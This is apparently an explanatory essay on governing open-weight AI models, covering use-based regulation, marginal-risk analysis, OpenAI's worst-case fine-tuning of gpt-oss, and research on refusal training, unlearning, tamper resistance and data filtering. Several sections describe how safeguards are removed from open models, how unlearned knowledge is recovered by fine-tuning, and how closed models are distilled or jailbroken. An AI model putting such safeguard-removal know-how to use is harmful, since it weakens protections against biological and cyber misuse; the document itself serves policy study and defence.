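In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz makes the legal case for regulating how AI is used. A murderer is liable whatever weapon they use, and no separate body of law dictates how companies make hammers. Laws against fraud and civil rights violations also have no exception for AI. Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and more resources, but sees no need for new rules on how developers build models.

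Andreessen Horowitz was also among the 25 original signatories when Nvidia published the July letter. Microsoft had shepherded the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and by August 3 more than 270 companies and organisations had joined Nvidia in signing. The signatories ask for testing and for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei could probably agree if a harm counts as demonstrated once a test shows that a model could cause it. But if the harm must already have happened, protections would come only after someone had been hurt.

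Relying on punishment is also difficult because intent is invisible before the act. Police can sometimes intervene before the harm, since attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, but they need evidence, such as messages, purchases or a provider's records of what a customer asked. The provider has no such records when the model runs on private hardware. According to the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has observed that people who generate child abuse images prefer open models because they run offline, where there is little chance of detection.

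After someone misuses a model, they may be impossible to trace or too poor to compensate the victims. A use-based rule therefore works worst with public weights, although its supporters defend it mainly as a way to keep weights public.

### Controls that don't depend on the weights

In response, supporters of use-based rules propose putting duties on companies that host models, controlling the physical steps of an attack, and strengthening defences.

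Under the heading "Police the API, Not the Model", Stout favours duties on hosts, the companies that sell access to a model. The reasoning comes from law and economics, which often assigns responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A host sees customers open accounts, pay and send requests, and may notice a suspicious pattern long before a regulator does. Stout's main example is distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout treats this as a failure of the host's security, and argues that restricting open models would shield closed developers from the consequences of such failures.

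The same example shows how much a host can miss. Rescorla notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that the laboratories hid behind networks of proxies and mixed their queries with innocent ones. Moonshot accounted for over 3 million exchanges, while OpenAI alone was reportedly serving more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025. A would-be attacker with a few hundred questions about biology would be even harder to spot.

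Duties on hosts also miss people who run a model themselves. These duties could extend to companies that rent out computing, since few people own enough hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but this would catch fewer people as smaller models improve. They could also extend to sites that distribute weights. Transformer found thousands of versions of open models on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed, and a duty to take these down would at least make them harder for an unskilled person to find.

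Physical controls apply no matter which model an attacker used, if any. Howard suggested in 2023 that securing benchtop DNA printers would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. Rescorla, who thinks nobody can stop sophisticated users from misusing models, would restrict the materials for weapons, watch for attempts to buy them, and look for suspicious requests to synthesise dangerous agents. In DNA synthesis screening, a company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. An attacker then has to deceive the company as well as get good advice.

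How well this works depends on what an attacker finds difficult. Rescorla recalls an experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone. Getting the nuclear material would have been much harder, so guarding it makes sense. For chemical and biological weapons, many of the starting materials are easy to buy, but the laboratory techniques are difficult and sometimes dangerous to the person using them. A model that teaches technique is therefore more useful to an attacker, and controls on materials are less effective. Rescorla also mentions that models might help design variants that get past the checks at synthesis companies. Such screening is still worth having, but in biology it is a weaker substitute for control over the model than guarding the material is for nuclear weapons.

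The case for stronger defences is mostly about computer security. The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Stout adds that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, whereas open models running locally could check emails and logs cheaply. antirez complains that open-source maintainers outside the laboratories' access programmes miss bugs they could otherwise find, while determined attackers can train open models to find them.

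In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei rejects the assumption that broad access *necessarily* helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. Rescorla, who doesn't support restricting open models, also expects attackers to have the advantage for some time. He would start by securing hospitals, power and water systems, and widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it, because many of these have little money for security. AI could also rewrite old programs in safer languages. Engineers used Anthropic's Fable to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to Rust in under two weeks. But people can't easily review so much new code, so they have to trust that the model didn't introduce flaws.

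All three measures would be useful whatever governments decide about weights. But they would take time to put in place, and people can download a new model the day its developer publishes it. The argument for relying on these measures instead of rules on models is therefore stronger once they exist than while they are only proposed.

### Who bears the burden, and who gains power

Perault argues that start-ups, unlike large companies, can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to handle complicated rules. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), similarly argues that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make such tools. The July letter's signatories worry that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

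The burden depends on the rule. Mandatory testing with an exemption for less capable models, as Amodei proposes, would cost most start-ups nothing directly. Withholding weights affects many more people, including hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own machines and researchers who want to study how a model works. Requiring a licence to develop models, which Howard feared most, would give the licensing body great power.

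Use-based rules are not necessarily lighter than rules on models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* that regulating technology by use often produces a far broader set of rules. Rules on uses may apply to every bank, school and employer that adopts AI, while a rule on the most capable models applies to a handful of developers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of models or uses.

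Howard's fear about concentrated power has not come true yet, since open models are only months behind closed ones. This is weak evidence against Howard, because governments have not imposed the regime the essay warned about. Power also seems to depend on more than regulation, since training a model like Astra took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which few organisations could afford under any rules.

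Companies in this part of the debate have commercial interests at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build on them, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has hidden the difficult questions. But Axios noted that Google and OpenAI signed the July letter even though, like Anthropic, they sell mostly closed models, so a company's products don't reliably predict its position.

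### Access that depends on who the user is

A middle position is to keep the capability but make access to it depend on the user. In the system Wybitul describes, the provider sorts outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials each category requires. When a question calls for output in one of these categories, the system checks the user's credentials. Most questions require none, but advanced virology might require a research institution to confirm that the user works there. The system refuses plainly harmful requests no matter who makes them.

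Anthropic's verification programme for security teams already does something similar. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that accepted organisations meet fewer safeguards when they do legitimate security work on systems they have authority to protect. Because the safeguards depend on both the user's identity and the purpose of the work, they can be strict for unverified users without getting in the way of professionals.

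Credentials are only a rough guide to a user's purpose. The FBI concluded that the person who mailed anthrax to US politicians and journalists in 2001 was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any check. Criminals can also steal or fake accounts. A scheme that relies on institutions tends to exclude independent researchers, or the volunteer maintainers antirez has in mind. Wybitul acknowledges that such schemes make access unequal and reduce privacy. Still, an attacker who must obtain a credible identity and then work while the provider keeps records faces much more difficulty than one who downloads a file.

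All of this needs a host between the user and the model, so it doesn't work when anyone can download the complete weights. Two recent methods are meant to change that by separating capabilities inside the model.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small extra blocks to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, training always adjusts the virology block but adjusts the shared part of the network only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the block. The developer can then switch the block on for approved users and off for everyone else. In a model with 800 million weights, switching off a block weakened the model on that subject about as much as leaving the material out of training, and hardly affected its other abilities. When only half the data was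 labelled, the method removed more of the knowledge than filtering did. The model without the relevant block predicted text on the subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained without the labelled material.

For a public release, the developer could delete the virology block and publish the rest, which would be something like Model C. Approved virologists would have to get the full version from the developer, so the identity check would control access only to the unpublished part. Downloaders could also try to train the knowledge back in. Roland and colleagues tested this with about half a million tokens of text, and they expect that an attacker with much more text would partly recover the knowledge. The largest model they trained had 5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. They also caution that it may be impossible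 to cleanly separate harmful and useful capabilities that overlap substantially.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to lock some of a model's abilities within the published file. The secret key is a list of small parts of the network to swap with one another, involving about 5% of the weights. The file works as an ordinary model until someone with the key makes the swaps, which give it extra abilities. In one test, the rearranged model learned 400 invented biographies perfectly, while the public version could recall none. Attackers who fine-tuned the public version on half the biographies could not recover any of the other half, and knowing 85% of the key helped almost as little as knowing 5%.

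The method is not ready for dangerous capabilities. El Feghali and colleagues tested only models of 180 million and 650 million weights, tried three kinds of attack, and offer no proof of security. The attackers in their tests could learn any biography they had a copy of, but the other biographies existed nowhere else. Much of virology, by contrast, is in published papers that an attacker could use to teach the public version directly. The key is also easy to leak, because for a model with 100 billion weights it would take up about 266 kilobytes, small enough to email. A developer can't cancel a leaked key the way a host can close the account of a customer who shares a password, because people already have the file it unlocks.

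## What the model adds to what is already available

Much of virology is published, so an attacker who gets help from Model B could perhaps have got some of that help from a library. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing models, tools and published information allow.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure adapted from computer security. They thought that people were reaching opposite conclusions about open models partly because people compared the models with different things. An open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. Two studies they cite from early 2024 found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the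 internet alone. Today's models are far more capable, so those results are weak evidence of what a current model adds.

### Six steps, applied to Model B

The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For Model B, this could be a small trained group with a laboratory that wants to produce a known pathogen.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. The group already has textbooks, papers and search engines, and may have succeeded or failed with these before.
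3. List the existing defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, disease surveillance and vaccines.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk, given those defences. A trial in which some teams have Model B and others have only the internet would be better evidence than a test of what Model B knows.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the added risk. DNA companies might tighten their checks in months, but a new vaccine could take years.
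6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example that the group can get the materials it needs.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study could still be right, but didn't by itself show that open models increased the risk. They also found that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because people could fine-tune a model on a particular victim and run it on a laptop. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had other tools for this, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for it.

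A judgement like this can go out of date quickly. By autumn 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was seeing attackers combine automated tools with cheap open models. The framework also leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release one, and it covers only risks that people have already identified.

A 2023 executive order required the US Commerce Department to report on open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published that report in July 2024. It recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act on them, but did not recommend restricting open weights at that point. Zhang notes that governments consider such restrictions among the strongest available safeguards but have no clear rule for when to impose them.

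### How the baseline decides the answer

Anyone who estimates marginal risk has to say what the model is being compared with. Suppose that each of the ten attackers in the earlier pandemic example has a 0.1% chance of success with Model B, and that a success kills a million people. The other numbers here are also invented:

| What the attackers would use without Model B | Chance of success without it | Expected added deaths from Model B |
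|---|---|---|
| Papers and search engines | 0.01% | 9,000 |
| The best open model already published | 0.07% | 3,000 |
| A closed model, through a jailbreak or a stolen account | 0.09% | 1,000 |

The decision to publish Model B should depend on what these attackers would really use if it stayed private, which probably varies from one to the next. If five would rely on search engines, four on the open model and one on the closed model, publishing Model B adds 5,800 expected deaths. An opponent of publishing might instead quote the first row and a supporter the last, and both figures are calculated correctly.

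Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines, such as releasing the same model through an API. They warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since its safeguards can fail. But a company can fix a jailbreak or suspend a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Attackers may therefore end up getting less help from closed models again, while the help from published weights stays available.

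### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Other developers had estimated the harm from their open models by how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that refusal rates measure only the released version, which an attacker can change. They therefore trained the model to be as dangerous as they could and tested the result.

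OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of their model that almost never refused, a second that was as capable as possible in biology, and a third that was as capable as possible in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

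In the study, OpenAI assessed both absolute and marginal risk. For absolute risk, it asked whether the altered model reached "High" capability under its own safety framework. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating a known biological threat. For marginal risk, it asked whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It compared the altered model with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

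The four main biology tests had baselines from human experts:

| Test | Expert baseline | The biology version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Below |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in protocols that are not available online | 36.4% | Below |

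The released version scored zero on the long written questions because it refused to answer them, so testing only that version would have been badly misleading. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on laboratory know-how and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which gives results for the final release instead of a near-final version, puts o3 ahead on laboratory know-how as well.

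The biology version's scores were closer to those of its open rivals. It was about level with Kimi K2 on know-how and slightly better than DeepSeek's model on published protocols. It was statistically indistinguishable from all three rivals on the long questions, but clearly better on the unpublished protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. The altered model performed about as well as o3 in those tests and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

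The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3, even with twelve attempts at each puzzle. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching code in private, but would deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed. None of the models completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. They usually failed because they managed time badly, mishandled tools or abandoned promising approaches, and more training on security puzzles did not fix these problems.

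OpenAI concluded that the worst-case version did not reach High in either field. It said the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The evidence for a small marginal risk is fairly good, partly because some comparisons gave gpt-oss an advantage. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models and ran them without web browsing on its own biology tests, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, since their training sets were small and their software tools were simple.

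Publishing the gpt-oss weights would also have added more if OpenAI had done it before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. The other two were released partway through the process, and OpenAI found that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology.

The conclusion about absolute risk is harder to check. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six. The remaining urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

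Scoring below o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 was itself close to High. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published protocols. METR also notes that its review did not cover what might happen if a better-funded company retrained gpt-oss and published the result. A biology start-up could do this with good intentions, and an attacker could then start from its model.

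### A baseline that moves within months

The open models that OpenAI used for comparison are now old. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

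The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because there were fewer simulations than tasks. It also cautions that the estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

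The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. An open model no more capable than existing ones can still add risk if it lets attackers make many more attempts for the same money.

How much a model adds depends on which models it is compared with. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which AISI produced with its US counterpart, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network. GLM-5.2, the best open model of June, completed 11, and the most capable US models completed 28.5. K3 therefore added nothing new compared with the closed frontier, but it took an attacker six steps further on average than GLM-5.2 did, and it finished the attack in one of ten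 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to break into.

The evaluators switched off the US models' outer safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help from those models. For an attacker who can't get past a closed model's filters, GLM-5.2 is therefore a more realistic baseline than the US models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

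A developer could argue that publishing a model poses little marginal risk if attackers can already download one with similar dangerous skills. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the performance of Beam, the US company's first open-weight model, as competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. But this doesn't establish that Beam's dangerous skills are similar too, because two models with similar overall scores may differ greatly in biology or hacking.

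Reflection AI also says that running Beam takes a third to a quarter of the computing that many comparable models need. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors that could change a model's marginal risk even if its test scores don't. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe the model as released, so they are more relevant to casual misuse than to what a skilled attacker could do after fine-tuning it.

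### Many small steps

If each developer compares its model only with the latest open models, a long series of releases can raise the risk greatly even though each one seems to add little. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that open releases don't gradually reach High or Critical capability without any obvious jump.

Suppose the ten attackers each start with a 0.01% chance of success. Each new open model raises that chance by 20% over the previous one, and every developer considers a rise of less than 25% insignificant.

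| Open models released | Chance of success | Multiple of the starting chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.021% | 2.1 | 2,070 |
| 8 | 0.043% | 4.3 | 4,300 |
| 12 | 0.089% | 8.9 | 8,920 |

All twelve releases pass the test, but together they make an attack almost nine times as likely to succeed. Each model also adds more expected deaths than the one before it. The twelfth adds about 1,490, more than the starting total, although its developer can truthfully report the same 20% rise as the first model's developer.

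Scores on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test, rose even faster in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.3 scored 30 points more than GLM-5.2, but only about 22 more than Kimi K3, which came out between them and scored 32%. These scores are not probabilities of harm, but they show how much of a rise can be missed when each new model is compared with a baseline that changes every month.

One solution is for a regulator to compare every model with a fixed baseline, either what attackers could do in a chosen year or what they could do without any AI, and limit the total rise. If the limit were five times the starting chance, the first eight invented models would pass and the ninth, at 5.2 times, would fail. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows this, since the baseline need not be the present state of the world.

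The ninth developer can reasonably object to being restricted when the first eight faced no restriction and together added far more to the total. Attackers already have the eighth model and 4.3 times their original chance, so withholding the ninth prevents only a further increase of 0.9 times that original chance. If a rival publishes a similar model the next month, withholding the ninth achieves almost nothing.

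A limit on every developer partly addresses this complaint, because the rival would have to withhold its model too. The ninth developer's decision then helps keep the chance at 4.3 times instead of delaying the next rise by a month. A limit on only one country's developers would work less well, since open models come from several countries.

A fixed baseline also has to allow for better defences. If DNA companies improved their checks enough to halve every attacker's chance, the ninth model would pass, because attackers would have only 2.6 times the starting chance. A developer needs both comparisons, since the fixed one better shows when the total risk has become too high and the one with current models better shows how much a single developer could change by withholding a model. If the total is already too high but one more model adds little, improving defences may save more lives than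 withholding that model.

### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model mainly delays access to its capabilities, and the delay is longer for some people than for others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this delay with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a closed model or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include small organisations and volunteer software maintainers, who may have fewer alternatives than a state agency.

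Each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The rate λ measures how quickly this happens, and the average wait is 1/λ years. If the developer publishes the model, everyone has the capability at once. If it withholds the model, the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). So the capability that publication adds for a group at that date is:

*Added capability = q × e^(−λt)*

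Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group. With the illustrative rates that Commey uses, and equal usefulness, the results after one year are:

| Group | λ | Average wait for a substitute | Share of the capability that publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | near 0 | very long | nearly 100% |

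In this example, withholding the model denies more capability to defenders than to sophisticated attackers. But opportunistic attackers gain the most from publication, so the table alone doesn't justify publishing. With different rates, sophisticated attackers can also gain more than defenders. If λ is 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds about 3.7 times as much capability for the attackers as for defenders.

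To compare policies, Commey adds up their benefits and harms over time:

*Welfare = discounted total of (benefits − harms) − one-time losses*

Discounting makes later years count less. Benefits include privacy, competition and local control. Harms include opportunistic misuse, and they increase as sophisticated attackers pull ahead of defenders. The one-time losses cover irreversible consequences, such as published weights remaining in circulation.

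The policies are controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove an open model's safeguards. Safeguards can still be worthwhile because they deter opportunists, as long as they don't obstruct defenders too much.

Two equally capable models can therefore warrant different decisions, though a rule based only on capability would treat them the same. Suppose two models are equally good at finding flaws in software. When the first is ready, a similar open model has been available for months, and thousands of maintainers could use the new one to repair their own code. Publishing it adds little for attackers and may help defenders. When the second is ready, no open model has this skill, and the flaws it finds are mainly in hospital equipment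 that takes years to update. Publishing it gives attackers something new, while defenders can't quickly fix the flaws.

The value of giving defenders a head start depends on similar details. If selected defenders put protection in place at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they finish before publication and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute is:

*P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

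Here λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. With Commey's illustrative values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a two-week head start like the one before GLM-5.3's release gives a chance of about 9%. If defenders are much slower (μ = 0.5) and attackers much faster (λ = 4), a full year's head start gives only 11%, and a longer one would add almost nothing.

Commey also compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures depend heavily on the choice of assumptions, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, controlled access rose to 32.3% and open weights with safeguards fell to 33.4%.

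Nobody has measured most of the quantities that would settle the matter, including how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, how many opportunists a public release would add, and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. AISI's figure of four to seven months compares release dates, not the time a particular attacker would need to find a substitute. Developers are therefore partly guessing whether they say that withholding a model would gain useful time or that publishing it would make no difference.

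## How hard it is to remove a capability: the evidence

A developer who could remove the dangerous skill from Model B wouldn't have to guess how much time they would gain by withholding its weights. Researchers try to do this in three main ways: they teach the model to refuse, delete the knowledge after training, or leave it out of training. They mostly test these methods on harmless or less harmful stand-ins, such as medicine, geography or a programming language, so that nobody has to handle the truly dangerous material.

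A method has to remove the harmful ability without ruining the useful ones. Proud and Fram of Reflection AI, the developer of Beam, state this as a pair of conditions in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026). In simplified form:

*Loss of useful ability ≤ ε*

*Greatest harmful ability, after any attack within budget B and under any form of questioning ≤ τ*

ε is how much damage the developer will accept, and τ is how much harmful ability it will tolerate. Because the second condition limits the greatest harmful ability, a safeguard that withstands nineteen attacks but fails against the twentieth doesn't meet it. The budget is needed because someone with enough money can train a new model from scratch, so no change to the weights can make a capability impossible to restore. The aim is to make restoring it expensive.

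### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal training changes whether a model answers. To find out what it leaves behind, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from half a billion to 405 billion weights. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions that models rarely refuse, and compliance with a separate set of plainly dangerous requests. Then they multiplied the two:

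*Effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests granted*

As released, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. Without their safeguards, they complied with up to 95%. Their knowledge was about the same as before, so refusal training had masked it without removing it. Removing the safeguards took little compute. One of the two techniques lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the other had almost no effect on quality, so an attacker can remove the safeguards without making the model much worse.

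The formula gives only a rough measure. Each knowledge question has four options, so a model that knew no biology but complied with every request would still score about 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that models may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used in their place.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues note that this can happen with common, harmless data, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records could end up with one that refuses less.

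Developers can strengthen refusals against a particular attack, but the protection may not carry over to others. Proud and Fram trained three copies of a model to withstand one known attack, and these went on refusing at least 89% of the time, while copies with ordinary refusal training stopped refusing altogether. Further training defeated both kinds. By the first measurement, after eight steps, all six copies had largely stopped refusing. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a batch of examples.)

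### Deleting knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that a model couldn't provide dangerous information even without refusals. Researchers first needed a way to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One question is about which viral vector, a virus adapted to carry genes, works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. The questions are harmless, but they are so closely related to dangerous knowledge that a model that can no longer answer them has probably lost some of that knowledge too.

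Random guessing scores 25% on average, but a model can do better without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore made stricter versions of the test, including one in which the model never sees the options side by side.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. As a model reads, each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the later layers work from. RMU makes these numbers useless for hazardous text and tries to leave them alone for everything else. It does so by training the model to minimise:

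*‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²*

*h* is the representation in the model being changed, *h₀* the representation in the original model, and *u* a fixed random direction. *c* sets how far to push, and α sets the weight on preserving other abilities. The first term is small when all hazardous text produces the same meaningless representation. The second is small when other text produces the same representations as in the original model.

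RMU can work well, judged by test scores alone. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on recent open models. On a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, RMU cut the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%, while the score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, stayed at 82.4%. Gradient ascent, a cruder method, trains the model to predict hazardous text badly. It reduced the biology score to chance but also cut MMLU to 28.1%.

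*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that a low score may mean the knowledge has been suppressed rather than removed. In one of Proud and Fram's experiments, models with the deepest RMU edits picked the right completion for only 47% to 60% of geography facts. The same models identified the right answer every time when the testers changed the form of the question.

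The test for latent capability also helps distinguish deleted knowledge from hidden knowledge. Evaluators train the model further and see how quickly the knowledge comes back. Training on unrelated material is especially informative because the model can't relearn the knowledge from it.

Jin and colleagues gave their models 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training, with the life-science parts taken out. The Qwen3.5 model treated with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on the biology questions, recovering 87% of the points it had lost. Two other models treated with RMU, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, recovered 97% and 64% of their lost points. Most of the knowledge had evidently been hidden rather than removed, and an ordinary customer could have brought it back without meaning to.

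Rapid recovery is good evidence of hidden knowledge, but not proof. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives an example in which training leaves out a set of data entirely, yet the model recovers in a single step of fine-tuning. A developer can therefore show that the information is gone without showing that it would be hard to put back, which matters more once the weights are public.

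Some unlearning may disappear when the model is saved, before anyone attacks it. Developers often train a model's weights at higher precision than they release them, and rounding can erase a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. In early runs with two gentle unlearning methods, Proud and Fram found that the effect on the saved model was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller than on the version still in training. A developer therefore has to test the exact file it plans to release.

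A newer method, K-FADE, doesn't survive full fine-tuning either, but the developer can reapply the same change afterwards, according to *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026). This could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own machines, but not once a stranger has downloaded the weights, since they have no reason to reapply the change.

### Training a model to resist retraining

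Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a removed capability from being restored. One approach, used in TAR, is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training, measure how much of the capability it recovers, and adjust the weights so that the next attempt recovers less. Another method, RepNoise, pushes the model's representations of hazardous text towards random noise. Other methods look for weights at which small changes make little difference.

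How durable these safeguards seem depends heavily on the test. In late 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise and, as Dombrowski and colleagues recount, found that small changes to the attack's settings could defeat safeguards meant to resist tampering. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports a similar result for several well-known unlearning methods, only some of which are claimed to be robust. None prevented relearning once the testers had tried enough settings. With the gentlest settings, relearning had still not converged after 510 steps, so a tester who tried only those could easily have reported that the safeguard was durable.

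As with searches for hidden capabilities, a failed attempt to defeat a safeguard is weaker evidence than a successful one. The developer also has an incentive to stop testing once the safeguard holds, while an attacker can keep trying.

Tamper-resistant training can also damage the model. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR, one such method, because it was delicate, took a lot of computing, and had made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks in earlier tests. They say further training could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps or fewer. Their own attacks ran for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. At that rate, 500 steps would take about 50 minutes.

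### Never teaching it

Data filtering, the method behind Model C, avoids the problem of deleting a capability from a trained model. The closest real counterpart to Model C is *Deep Ignorance*, a project by the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered hundreds of millions of documents in two stages to limit the computing required. They first checked each document against a list of terms drawn from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model then classified the rest, and those it labeled hazardous were removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

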